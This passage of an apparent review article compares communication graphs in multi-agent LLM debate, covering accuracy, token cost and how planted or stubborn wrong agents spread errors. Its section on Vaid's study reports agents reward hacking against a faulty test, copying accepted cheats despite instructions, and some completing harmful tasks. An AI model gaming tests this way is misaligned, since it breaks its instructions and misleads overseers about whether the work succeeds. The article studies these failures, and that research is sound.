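| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 83.5 | 86.5 | 84.5 |
| Images, GPT-4o | 53.0 | 58.2 | 57.8 | 55.4 | 59.4 |
| Helpfulness, GPT-3.5 | 57.0 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 57.0 | 59.0 |
| Helpfulness, Mistral 7B | 62.6 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 64.6 | 66.6 |
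| Harmlessness, GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 68.5 |
| Harmlessness, Mistral 7B | 60.0 | 60.7 | 62.2 | 60.4 | 61.7 |
| Average | 62.8 | 65.6 | 66.1 | 64.9 | 66.5 |

The cycle matched or beat the complete graph on every task and was one percentage point more accurate on average. But accuracy did not rise steadily as links were removed. At density 3/5, teams did worse than on the complete graph in five of the seven comparisons and better in only one. If fewer links helped in general, these teams should have done somewhat better than those on the complete graph too.

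Chance could easily produce differences of this size. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 64%, the standard error of a measured accuracy is 4.8 points. The standard error of the difference between two teams that answer separate sets of 100 questions is 6.8 points. The noise is smaller here because all graphs shared the same questions and first answers, so the difference depends only on questions that one graph gets right and the other gets wrong. If there are ten such questions in a hundred, the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 points, and the largest gain in the table, 3.5 points on MATH, is roughly one standard error.

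The published margins of error are smaller, at most 2.3 points for any of the debates, because they reflect only the variation between repeated debates on the same questions. They don't account for chance in the choice of questions or in the single set of first answers.

A second experiment in the same paper also suggests that the ups and downs in accuracy are noise. Li and colleagues replaced the fixed links with random ones, so that each agent saw any other agent's answer with a probability equal to the density. On GSM8K, the 86.5% peak that fixed links had produced at density 3/5 did not recur. The teams with random links scored 84.5% at density 4/5, 83.5% at 3/5 and 84.0% at 2/5, compared with 84.5% for the complete graph.

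Sparser debates reduce input tokens much more clearly than they improve accuracy. Agents on the cycle processed between 33% and 54% fewer input tokens than agents on the complete graph. The cycle has 60% fewer links, but token use falls by less because every prompt also contains the question and instructions, and because agents don't read each other's responses in the first round.

### Why fewer neighbours might help

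Li and colleagues offer two explanations for how a sparse debate can be as accurate as a dense one. To test the first, they showed a single agent between two and five solutions by others to each of three GSM8K questions, varying the share of solutions that were right. They ran each combination 100 times. Seeing more solutions made the agent more likely to answer correctly when most of them were right, and much less likely when most were wrong. Dense links should therefore help on easy questions and hurt on hard ones.

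This could favour sparse debates, because the team's answer depends on a vote. On an easy question, the majority is usually right before the debate starts, so the extra help mostly just makes it unanimous. On a hard question, the majority is usually wrong, and the team can reach the right answer only if some agents resist it. But sparse links can also hurt on easy questions, because an agent can have two wrong neighbours even when most of the team is right, as in the earlier example of nine agents in a cycle. Three questions are too few to tell which effect is larger.

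The other explanation is that sparse teams debate for longer. Once all the agents agreed, they almost never changed their answer, and teams with fewer links took more rounds to agree. This resembles transient diversity, except that agents in a closed-book debate get no new evidence from the extra rounds.

Those extra rounds seem to add little accuracy. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control* (2026) tested teams of eight agents, each reading two others per round. With GPT-4o-mini on five sets of questions, teams whose agents read new, randomly chosen peers each round averaged 76.9% accuracy after 14 rounds. Teams that stopped after round 3 averaged 77.3% and used about a fifth of the tokens, 12,400 per question instead of 57,400.

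The researchers repeated the comparison on three of the question sets with other models, up to GPT-5.6 Luna from 2026. Luna's teams averaged 82.0% at round 3 and 79.3% at round 14, and reaching round 3 again cost less than a quarter as much as reaching round 14. GPT-4.1 was the exception, with its accuracy on GSM8K rising from 91.3% at round 3 to 96.0% at round 14. Every agent read two others throughout, so the experiment doesn't directly test density, but the results make it less likely that sparse debates are accurate because they last longer.

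### Later comparisons

Other researchers have since compared the complete graph with the cycle and found mixed results. The table shows each experiment's accuracy, averaged over its sets of questions. In every experiment, the debating teams produced more text than the independent vote did.

| Experiment | Independent vote | Complete graph | Cycle | Cycle minus complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, six agents | 62.8% | 65.6% | 66.5% | +1.0 |
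| Li and colleagues, four agents, GSM8K only | 81.0% | 81.7% | 82.7% | +1.0 |
| Choi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 76.9% | 73.8% | 73.3% | −0.5 |
| Choi and colleagues, Llama 3.1-8B | 72.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | +0.6 |
| *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology* | 77.0% | 80.8% | 78.8% | −2.0 |

The last experiment closely resembles the first. It also used six copies of GPT-3.5, with 300 questions each from GSM8K and two sets of logic and common-sense questions, but the cycle did worse than the complete graph on all three. This may be partly because the two setups differed in more than their links. On GSM8K, the cycle used 72% fewer tokens than the complete graph but carries only 60% fewer messages per round, so its messages were probably also shorter, or its debates stopped earlier.

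Shorter messages probably don't explain the whole gap. When the researchers restored full-length messages in their own method, token use rose by 82% but accuracy by only 0.2 points. Motger and colleagues count roughly a dozen interacting choices in the design of any debate, and consider comparisons between studies unreliable when the studies don't state those choices.

Every difference in accuracy is two points or less, so these results mostly support the claim that sparse debate loses little accuracy. That is enough for a designer who wants to save money. The Zollman effect would require sparse debate to be consistently more accurate, and the results don't show that.

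Establishing either claim to within a point would take much larger experiments. If two graphs produce different results on 10% of questions, an experiment needs about 8,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain, and about as many to rule out a one-point loss. None of these experiments was nearly that large, and none used a current reasoning model. Shen and colleagues, who also varied density, favour moderately sparse graphs over either extreme.

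### Five arrangements of a mixed team

*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) covers a wider range of densities, and its results suggest the opposite. Its teams combined four models from different families (Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1-8B, Gemma 3 12B and Phi-4) with five prompt styles. The researchers arranged the agents in five ways and took a vote of all their answers. One arrangement is a tree, in which agents at the bottom answer first and each agent above them reads two answers from the level below. Another is a hub, in which one agent reads the answers of all the others, and the others read none. With N agents, both use 1/N of the possible one-way links.

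| Arrangement | Share of possible one-way links | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 0 | 62.4% |
| Tree | 1/N | 61.8% |
| Hub | 1/N | 63.0% |
| Chain, each agent reading all earlier ones | 1/2 | 63.8% |
| Complete graph | 1 | 65.0% |

The denser arrangements were more accurate, apart from the tree. Most of the complete graph's advantage came from three sets of questions: MMLU-Pro, which tests expert knowledge; TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions; and a collection of hard reasoning puzzles. On trivia and school arithmetic, it was barely more accurate than no communication.

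The comparison favours the complete graph in one respect, because only the agents in that graph answered twice. The extra answers could account for some of the gain.

The same study also lets us estimate how often communication turns right answers wrong. The researchers compared each agent's answer in every arrangement with its answer to the same question when the team didn't communicate. On MMLU-Pro, 19.2% of right answers became wrong on the complete graph. But 17.1% also became wrong in the hub arrangement, where all agents but one still read nothing, because the researchers ran the models again and models answer partly at random.

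| Set of questions and arrangement | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, hub | 17.1% | 12.7% |
| MMLU-Pro, complete graph | 19.2% | 20.2% |
| TruthfulQA, hub | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| TruthfulQA, complete graph | 25.6% | 11.1% |

Compared with the hub, which serves as a rough baseline for chance, full communication increased losses by 2 to 3 points and corrections by 5 to 8 points. These agents were somewhat more readily persuaded by right answers than by wrong ones, and dense links should help when that is true. Their mixture of models may have contributed, because an agent from another model family is more likely to offer an answer that the agent reading it had not considered.

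### Does it matter which links remain?

Two graphs with equal density can link different agents, so a well-chosen sparse graph might beat both the complete graph and a random sparse graph. Several methods try to learn which links to keep. AgentPrune, for example, gives each possible link a probability of carrying a message, adjusts that probability according to how well the team does on practice questions, and then removes the least useful links.

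*Do We Need Complex Topology Control* found no benefit from such learning. The researchers adapted AgentPrune to their teams of eight GPT-4o-mini agents and compared it with six simpler rules, including a fixed cycle, randomly chosen peers, and a rule that changed the pattern when the agents disagreed more. Each agent always read two others per round for 14 rounds. All seven averages fell between 75.7% and 77.1%. The learned links scored 76.3%, the same as the cycle and slightly below random peers at 76.9%. Identical agents with the same prompt should produce similar scores under each rule, because none is consistently a better source than the others.

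Selecting which agents communicate did appear to help in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology*. In every round, its method, DySCo, selects two neighbours for each agent to read, giving priority to those that have been reliable, state high confidence, and disagree with the reader. Averaged over the three sets of questions, DySCo scored 82.7%, against 78.9% for two random neighbours and 80.8% for the complete graph. It used less than a third of the complete graph's tokens.

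However, DySCo changes more than the links between agents. A verifier, which can be another language model, scores the agents' reasoning, and the final vote gives more weight to trusted and confident agents. Without the trust weights, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84.3% to 81.5%, only one point above random neighbours and slightly below the complete graph. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from information about which agents are right. An independent vote that used the same verifier might produce some of that gain, but the experiment didn't include one.

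*Hear Both Sides* (2026) also selects by disagreement, and passes on only the messages that differ most from one another.

Randomly removing links can lower accuracy when a method has already designed the graph for the task. In *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) randomly deleted between 5% and 80% of the links from graphs that the program G-Designer had produced for Qwen3-8B agents. They tried ten random deletions at each level. Most lowered accuracy on tests of knowledge and programming, although a few left it unchanged or raised it.

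To find which links could be removed without harm, they deleted one link at a time on practice questions and reran the team. A link counted as important if removing it made the team's answer worse or made its answers vary more between repeated runs. They then trained a program to predict, from a new question and graph, which links the team could do without, so that those tests would not have to be repeated.

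This pruning cut token use by 20% to 26% and raised average accuracy by 0.4 to 1.1 points when applied to graphs from four design methods, including AgentPrune and G-Designer. Token use fell in all 24 combinations of method and question set, while accuracy rose in 16, stayed the same in one and fell in seven. As with the cycle, the reduction in token use is more dependable than the gain in accuracy. The best pruned system averaged 90.7%, against 88.8% for a vote among independent answers from the same model, but the vote didn't have an equal token budget.

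An agent's position matters more when some agents are better than others. Li and colleagues put one GPT-3.5 agent in a star network with five Mistral 7B agents and had them judge harmlessness, a task on which GPT-3.5 was the stronger model. The team averaged 67.0% accuracy over the rounds of debate with GPT-3.5 at the hub and 65.8% with it at an outer position. The same six agents scored 64.0% when they voted independently.

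The stronger model's answer reached every other agent in one round when that model was at the hub, but when it was at a point, its answer first had to pass through a weaker agent, which could garble or reject it. The linear pooling model described earlier provides a similar explanation, since it gives the hub's first opinion three times the weight of any other agent's.

The 1.2-point difference is again small for an experiment of this size. A group of only GPT-3.5 agents voting independently also scored 67.0% on harmlessness, though possibly on different questions. If one available model is clearly better than the rest, a designer may do as well by asking only that model.

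### What the same budget buys without debate

The choice between sparse and dense debate matters less if an independent vote is more accurate than both for the same money. Choi and colleagues, for example, found that a single Llama agent had an accuracy of 62.0%. Debate on the complete graph raised this by seven points, while a vote on the agents' first answers raised it by ten.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared debate with voting on 23 small models, using nine answers for each method. Three agents debated for three rounds, while the vote used nine independent answers from the same model. Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 points on GSM8K and by 6.6 points on a broad test of knowledge, but it had no advantage over the vote on any of the four tasks. The vote also took less compute, because its prompts didn't include other answers.

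In mixed teams, nearly all the benefit of debating came from the first exchange. Accuracy rose from 84.6% with one round of answers to 87.2% with two, then stayed flat through five rounds. That agrees with the finding that teams of eight gained little after round 3.

The mixed teams in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* allow a similar comparison. Ten agents voting independently were right 60.3% of the time, and twenty were right 64.3% of the time. Ten agents reached 63.0% with the best communication arrangement for each set of questions, which the researchers could identify only afterwards. Ten agents on the complete graph also produce twenty answers, so for the same number of answers, adding voters worked at least as well as adding communication. However, the ten extra voters brought new combinations of model and prompt, which extra copies of a single model would not.

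Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, counted tokens instead of answers. They suppose that an agent has a fixed window of W tokens, which must hold both what it reads and what it writes. If the question takes q tokens, other overhead c, and each message m, an agent in a complete graph of n agents has

g = W − q − c − (n − 1)m

tokens left for its own reasoning. They model an agent's accuracy as an S-shaped function of g. Below a certain length there is no room for a solution, and beyond it more room adds little. An independent voter reads no messages, so it keeps the whole window apart from q and c.

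The formula also works for sparser graphs if the number of neighbours replaces n − 1. In an invented example, six agents each have a 1,500-token window, the question and overhead take 150 tokens, and each message takes 200.

| Arrangement | Messages read | Tokens left for reasoning | Chance that a solution fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent vote | 0 | 1,350 | 99% |
| Cycle | 2 | 950 | 97% |
| Complete graph | 5 | 350 | 61% |

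The last column uses one of Nguyen and colleagues' curves, g³ / (g³ + 300³), for problems whose typical solution takes 300 tokens. In this example the cycle would easily beat the complete graph because its agents have more room to reason, not because of the Zollman effect. With a window of 8,000 tokens, the chance is above 99.9% in all three arrangements, and the advantage disappears. An experiment with tight length limits could therefore find a benefit from sparse links that would be absent in a team with ample room.

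Nguyen and colleagues tested five open models on four reasoning tasks. An independent vote matched or beat debate in 93% of the 980 settings where both had the same window and team size. Debate did significantly better in only 0.5% of settings, or about five. The vote's lead was largest in small windows and almost vanished in large ones.

Instead of debating, agents can also revise their own answers without seeing anyone else's. *The Cost of Consensus* compared teams that did this with debates among ten agents. The agents were copies of one of three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as solitary revision, and its accuracy was equal or lower. Having agents read fewer peers did little to keep them independent, because they often adopted the majority's answer even when they read only two.

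Some comparisons favour debate over voting. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) gave debate and voting the same compute limit and found debate slightly ahead on average, though many of its wins were offset by losses. A review in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which debate beat an equally expensive vote by 1.3 points, within the margin of error. Zhao and colleagues found a larger advantage for debate among Qwen3-4B agents, but it came mostly from one set of questions.

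The same review shows how small these differences are compared with the effect of the choice of model. In the experiment with the 1.3-point lead, the researchers also compared models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters from the same family. They tried the smaller model in four kinds of system and many configurations, but none did as well as a single answer from the larger model.

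## How does one agent's error spread through a team?

To trace how errors and corrections spread, researchers plant an answer in one agent and follow its effect on the rest of the team.

### Planting wrong answers and right ones

Shen and colleagues tested how planted answers affect teams of six GPT-3.5 agents, each with its own role, on MMLU, a multi-subject multiple-choice exam. For each communication graph, they collected 500 questions the team had answered correctly and 500 it had answered incorrectly. They planted wrong answers in the first set and right answers in the second, then counted how often this changed whether the team was right. The graphs ranged from a chain to the complete graph, with random links added or removed to create the ones in between.

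Sparser teams resisted planted errors better but made less use of a planted right answer. The score for spreading errors was highest on the complete graph and up to 19% lower on the chain. The score for spreading right answers was lowest on the chain and 10.5% higher on the complete graph. When no answers were planted, accuracy peaked at a moderate density.

The six agents in these teams answered in a fixed order, and messages ran only from earlier agents to later ones. The densest such graph, the complete graph, has 15 one-way links, half as many as a usual debate in which all six agents read one another. An error can reach every later agent in both the chain and the complete graph, but in the chain it has to pass through everyone in between. If each reader repeats an error half the time, the sixth agent has a 1 in 2 chance of repeating the first agent's mistake when it reads that agent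 directly. Through the chain, the chance is 1 in 32, though right answers can also get lost on the way.

### What the score does to the comparison

The published percentages understate the effect of density because of how Shen and colleagues calculated the score. For each question, let c_i be 1 if planting an answer in agent i changes whether the team is right, and 0 if it doesn't. The score for a team of N agents is

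(1/N) × Σ c_i / √d_i,

where d_i is the agent's degree. Dividing by √d_i gives less weight to agents with many links, on the grounds that such agents naturally have more influence. But that extra influence is part of what a comparison of dense and sparse graphs is meant to measure.

In a complete graph of six agents, every agent has degree 5, so each change in the team's answer counts for 1/√5, or 0.447. In the chain, a change counts for 1 if it comes from either end and 0.707 if it comes from one of the four agents in the middle, for an average of 0.805. If planted errors changed the team's answer equally often in both graphs, the chain's score would be 80% higher. It was 19% lower, so changes must have been much rarer in the chain. The table removes the weighting, assuming that changes were equally common at every position and that the published percentages are relative.

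| | Chain | Complete graph |
|---|---|---|
| Score for errors | 81 | 100 |
| Errors that changed the team's answer | 45 | 100 |
| Score for right answers | 100 | 110.5 |
| Right answers that changed the team's answer | 100 | 199 |

A planted error was therefore about 2.2 times as likely to change the team's answer on the complete graph as on the chain, and a planted right answer was about twice as likely. The assumption about positions matters little. If all the changes on the chain had come from its ends, or all from its middle, the rate at which errors changed the answer there would still be between 36% and 51% of the rate on the complete graph.

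Extra links thus strengthened right and wrong answers by similar amounts, which helps explain how density can greatly affect the spread of errors but only slightly affect accuracy. But some of the changes probably had nothing to do with the planted answers, because a model can answer differently when researchers run it again.

Shen and colleagues also compared graphs using the newer GPT-4o. Across six question sets, the chain averaged 84.5%, random graphs 85.3% and the complete graph 82.2%. Yet the debate procedure of Du and colleagues scored 87.5% in the same comparison, even though its agents normally read all the others' answers. So the order in which agents speak may matter as much as the number of links.

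Another test in the paper favours denser graphs. Tampering with a single GPT-4o agent reduced the performance of simple sparse graphs, such as the chain and the tree, by up to 11.8%. A chain has no route around a bad agent, so an error in the middle can cut later agents off from everything the earlier ones worked out.

### A member that stays wrong

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NetSafe*, studied teams of six GPT-4o-mini agents with two-way links over ten rounds. One agent in each team kept defending a wrong answer, and the researchers measured the accuracy of the other five. They concluded that well-connected teams are more vulnerable, based partly on the finding that the graph they call a star did worst on two of three sets of questions.

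The paper's own figures suggest another explanation, because the wrong agent's position changed along with the density. The "star" has an efficiency score (the average of 1/distance over all pairs of agents) of 0.833, but a true six-agent star, with five links, would score 0.667. A score of 0.833 takes ten links, and the wrong agent's centrality score matches that of the hub of a wheel, the graph from Zollman's simulations in which the outer agents also form a ring. Matching centrality scores in the same way places the wrong agent at the end of the chain and at the root of the tree.

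A model by Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, helps to separate position from density. It extends linear pooling by letting agents hold on to their initial beliefs. After many rounds, an honest agent's belief settles at

b_i = (1 − ψ) × s_i + ψ × Σ_j w_ij × b_j.

Here s_i is the agent's initial belief, w_ij is the weight it gives to neighbour j, and ψ measures how far it yields to its neighbours, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The wrong agent has a ψ of 0. If all the honest agents had a ψ of 1, a single wrong agent would eventually bring everyone in any connected team to its own belief, whatever the team's density.

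Suppose every honest agent reads the wrong agent and h honest ones, and gives them all equal weight. The wrong agent's opinion then makes up a share of

ψ / (1 + h(1 − ψ))

of each honest agent's final belief. With ψ = 0.5, that share is 50% in a star with the wrong agent at the hub, where h is 0. It falls to 25% in the wheel, where h is 2, and to 17% in the complete graph, where h is 4. Each of these steps adds links only between honest agents, because the wrong agent already reaches everyone.

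The next table compares the model's predictions for ψ = 0.5 with the changes in accuracy that Yu and colleagues measured between rounds 1 and 10.

| Graph | Links | Position of the wrong agent | Predicted share of others' beliefs | Facts | Common sense | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 10 | Hub | 25% | −28.2 | −10.6 | −2.0 |
| Complete | 15 | Any | 17% | −13.7 | −5.4 | −1.2 |
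| Tree | 5 | Root | 17% | −18.8 | −5.7 | −4.6 |
| Cycle | 6 | Any | 15% | −15.7 | −2.5 | −3.2 |
| Chain | 5 | End | 7% | −9.3 | +0.5 | −2.8 |

On facts and common sense, the wheel lost the most and the chain the least, as the model predicts. The complete graph has 50% more links than the wheel, yet it lost less on all three sets of questions. Comparing the cycle with the complete graph comes closest to isolating the effect of density, because the wrong agent has no special position in either. In the complete graph, the wrong agent has five readers instead of two, but each reader also hears from more honest agents. The model predicts that these effects nearly cancel, and neither graph did consistently better.

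The arithmetic results don't fit the model, though with 113 questions the differences are small enough to be chance. The wrong agent did little damage in arithmetic on any graph, perhaps because the others could check its working. On the complete graph, accuracy rose from 87.1% to 89.6% by the third round, then fell to 85.8%. The type of error also matters. When the wrong agent defended prejudiced statements instead of false facts, the others recognised the prejudice almost every time.

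Honest agents can limit the effect of an error only while there are enough of them. When Yu and colleagues increased the number of wrong agents from zero to five, arithmetic accuracy in the complete graph fell from 89% to 44%. The chain was the most accurate graph for five of the six numbers of wrong agents they tried.

Abedini and colleagues directly tested the effect of the wrong agent's position, using six language models and 200 multiple-choice questions. They measured the share of honest agents that started with the right answer but had abandoned it after ten rounds, counting only questions that the team got right when nobody misled it. In teams of six, the share was 65% with the wrong agent at the hub of a star, 33% on the complete graph, and 24% with the wrong agent at an outer position of the star. The star was therefore either the most or the least vulnerable graph, depending on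 which agent was wrong, even though its density stayed the same.

Their model also accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in the agents' stated beliefs. Plain averaging had failed to predict final opinions in the debates about Bitcoin and veganism, so adding an agent's attachment to its first belief seems important. In another experiment, *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) found a similar ranking of graphs, with false claims spreading least in rings, more in complete graphs, and most in networks where a few hubs have many links.

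### Why dense links helped in the simulations

In Holman and Bruner's simulations, dense links protected doctors from a biased drug company, because the company already reached everyone and each added link gave a doctor another honest source. Changing a team of language models from a wheel to a complete graph has the same effect, but starting from a cycle also gives the wrong agent more readers.

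The simulated doctors had another advantage, because any doctor the company persuaded began to produce honest results that counted against it. An agent that accepts a wrong answer in a closed-book debate produces no such evidence. It just repeats the answer and becomes another source of the error. Dense links should therefore protect a team better when its agents keep testing their beliefs than when they only exchange them.

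Holman and Bruner's doctors did better still when they could adjust how much they trusted each source, and this also works for language models. Abedini and colleagues scored each agent on ten practice questions and showed the scores to its neighbours. For Qwen3-235B, the share of right answers that agents abandoned fell from 22% to 3%, without any change to the links. The scores have to stay up to date, because otherwise agents will keep trusting one that performs well at first and goes wrong later.

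### When agents do different parts of the work

In the experiments so far, all the agents answered the same question. Many commercial teams instead divide a task, so an error in one part may go unnoticed because no other agent has done that part.

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared six existing systems of two to five agents on programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts. They made one agent in each system introduce errors. Performance dropped by 23.7% in linear systems, which pass work one way down a line, and by 10.5% in flat systems, whose agents talk as equals. It dropped by only 5.5% in hierarchical systems, where a higher-level agent oversees others that discuss the task.

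That ranking doesn't measure density. One of the flat systems has only two agents, so its single link makes it a complete graph. In the linear systems, the faulty agent was the programmer, and a tester downstream saw only that programmer's code. In one of the hierarchical systems, a judge chose between two debaters' answers, so the judge still had a sound answer when one debater was faulty. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical systems' resilience to this kind of duplication.

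Checking messages also helped, without reducing communication. The researchers told agents to challenge the messages they received and added an inspector to review and correct messages. Together, these measures restored up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the two more vulnerable systems that the researchers tried to repair.

*MESA* (2026) tested the effect of density more directly by corrupting one communication channel at a time. In a customer service task, this misled the team about 35% of the time in a chain and 10% of the time in a dense mesh. The final decision depended on facts split among the agents, so one bad channel in a chain could distort facts that reached the supervisor by no other route. A mesh has more routes, and each channel carries a smaller share of what the agents read. In a debate task, where all the agents could see the question, the rate never exceeded about 7%.

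Records of ordinary failures fit this explanation. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, analysed 851 runs of multi-agent systems and found that different structures tended to fail in different ways. In layered pipelines, which pass work forward from stage to stage, the typical problem was that agents withheld information or ignored what they received. Sparse links can therefore cause errors as well as contain them, by keeping a fact from the agent that needs it.

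### Cheating among 256 agents

Agents can also copy one another's behavior. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, which means passing by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which every correct program failed. The instructions told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task, and not to write code aimed at particular tests, although that was the only way to pass.

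In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One agent in each network was designed to cheat every time, and another 64 always submitted honest code. Among the rest, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. In networks where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

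The gap between 44% and 2% could partly reflect timing, because in later rounds agents were more likely both to cheat and to have a cheating neighbour. But Vaid also ran experiments that changed only what an agent saw. When the team's shared record contained no cheats, 44% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents, 17% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents and 9% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated. When it contained one cheat that the system had accepted, the rates were 96%, 58% and 86%. With three, they were 100%, 68% and 94%, so the first accepted cheat had a much larger effect than the next two combined.

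This pattern differs from averaging, in which honest neighbours dilute a bad one's influence. In another experiment, agents saw the work of six teammates, only one of whom had cheated. No labels showed which work the system had accepted, but 61 of 80 agents still cheated. The five honest teammates did little to offset the cheat's influence, probably because their programs had all failed the test while the cheat showed a way to pass it.

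Vaid varied how the links between agents were arranged but kept density fixed at about 2.4%, with every agent reading six of the other 255. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks where an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another. This clustering usually lengthens the paths between distant agents, which would slow the spread, but the experiment was too small to establish a difference.

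In a complete graph, all 255 other agents would see the planted cheat after one round. But each would see it as one of 255 submissions, and the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would notice and copy it.

Dense links would also carry warnings to more agents. When one of six teammates had cheated, one warning from an honest agent about the faulty test cut the number of cheats from 61 in 80 to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. In the large networks, 12% of agents cheated after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30% without them. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted the cheat. In that case, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the same cheat carried no label.

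Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell how much agents influence one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that picked up undesired behaviour from a shared message board. The agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to influence.

### Why do agents give up right answers?

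Errors spread partly because agents are more likely to believe a claim when more of their peers repeat it. *Colosseum* (2026) tested agents scheduling meetings while several others repeated the same false claim, for instance that a colleague was away all week. In most of the communication graphs tested, belief in the claim rose roughly in line with the number of agents repeating it. Earlier studies found similar effects. Single GPT-3.5 agents did worse on arithmetic as Li and colleagues showed them more solutions, most of which were wrong, and the agents in *The Cost of Consensus* often adopted the majority's answer after reading responses from only two peers.

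This kind of deference has a larger effect in denser teams because each agent hears from more teammates. An agent with two neighbours can hear a false claim from at most two others, while an agent in a complete graph of ten can hear it from nine. That agent could also hear a true claim from nine others, so whether the extra connections help depends on which answer most of the team starts with.

Agents also respond to signs of approval. Vaid showed agents the same cheat under different labels. 96% copied it when the record showed that the system had accepted it, compared with 68% when an added line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In their written reasoning, agents often cited the acceptance as justification. Approval can't fully explain the copying, because 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected in nearly every case. Agents may have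 treated the accepted cheat as permission and any visible cheat as a useful method.

The evidence on whether confident wording sways other agents is mixed. Abedini and colleagues found that instructing the honest agents to be more persuasive protected most consistently against a stubborn wrong agent, especially when they were also told to be stubborn. This suggests that assertive wording can influence agents whether or not the answer is right. In Vaid's experiments, however, a message from the cheater endorsing its own approach made almost no difference. With the message, 53 of 84 agents cheated, and without it, 54 did. Those agents could already see the code, so the endorsement may have added little information.

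An agent that holds firmly to its first answer is harder to mislead but also harder to correct, and Abedini and colleagues warn that teams of stubborn agents have more trouble reaching agreement. Stubbornness had the same drawback in Zollman's simulations.

How readily agents give way also varies between models. When faced with a stubborn, persuasive agent that was wrong, Ministral 3 14B agents abandoned 49% of their right answers, averaged over the three arrangements Abedini and colleagues tested, while GPT-OSS-120B agents abandoned 9%. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 agents reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where they saw an accepted cheat.

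The most dangerous graph can depend on the model. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) measured how often teams completed harmful tasks, which is a different kind of failure from a wrong answer. With Qwen3-VL, the rate was 37% in a star and about 20% in a chain or a mesh. With Llama 70B, the mesh had the highest rate, at 36%. With GPT-5.4, the rate was at most 3% in every graph, so changing the graph could reduce it only slightly.

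## Is there a density that is both accurate and safe from spreading errors?

Extra links help both right and wrong answers spread, and the teams Shen and colleagues tested were most accurate at a moderate density. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) tried to calculate in advance which densities would be both accurate and safe from spreading errors. They took an upper limit on the number of links from a model of epidemics and a lower limit from a model of voting.

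### When does one error become many?

The epidemic model tracks a single false claim. An agent starts out unaware of the claim and is exposed when it receives a message containing it. The agent then either rejects the claim or adopts it and repeats it to others. An agent that repeats the claim may later correct itself, then eventually lose that correction and become vulnerable again. These stages depend only on what agents write, so an observer can identify them from the message log.

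Suppose all agents are alike and each has k neighbours. An agent that repeats the claim exposes each neighbour to it τ times on average before correcting itself, and each exposure has a probability q of producing a new repeater. One repeating agent therefore produces an average of

q × τ × k

new ones. If this growth factor is below 1, each generation of repeaters is smaller than the last and the error dies out. If it is above 1, a small error tends to grow.

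When agents have different numbers of neighbours, the largest eigenvalue of the graph's link matrix replaces k. This matrix has a 1 wherever one agent can read another and a 0 elsewhere. Its largest eigenvalue is the factor by which the number of messages grows per step if every agent keeps passing on what it receives. In a six-agent star, the hub passes a message to five agents and each of them passes it back, so the number grows fivefold every two steps, or by √5 ≈ 2.24 per step. The figure is 2 for the cycle and 5 for the complete graph. By this measure, the star spreads errors slightly more readily than the cycle, although it has fewer links.

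The calculation also counts messages to agents that already have the claim, so it overstates growth in small teams. On a cycle, an agent has two neighbours, but if it receives the claim from one of them, it can pass it to only one new agent.

### How many links does an agent need?

For the lower limit, Niu and colleagues give each agent a private signal that is right with probability p. The agent also reads one signal from each of its k neighbours and adopts the majority view of all k + 1 signals, breaking ties at random. If the signals are independent and p is above 1/2, extra links never make the agent less accurate. The table shows the result when p is 65%.

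| Links per agent | Signals | Chance that the agent's majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 65.0% |
| 2 | 3 | 71.8% |
| 4 | 5 | 76.5% |
| 8 | 9 | 82.8% |
| 14 | 15 | 88.7% |
| 16 | 17 | 90.1% |
| 30 | 31 | 95.8% |

Adding a sixteenth signal to fifteen does not make an agent more accurate. The extra signal can change the result only by turning a one-vote lead into a tie, and it does this to right and wrong leads equally often. An agent that has to be right 90% of the time therefore needs 17 signals, or 16 links.

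In their main example, Niu and colleagues combine this target with a team of 32 agents and set τ to 0.12. The growth factor is below 1 if k is less than 1 / (qτ).

| Chance of adoption per exposure (q) | Links must be fewer than | Numbers of links that meet both limits | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 50 | 16 to 31 | 0.52 to 1 |
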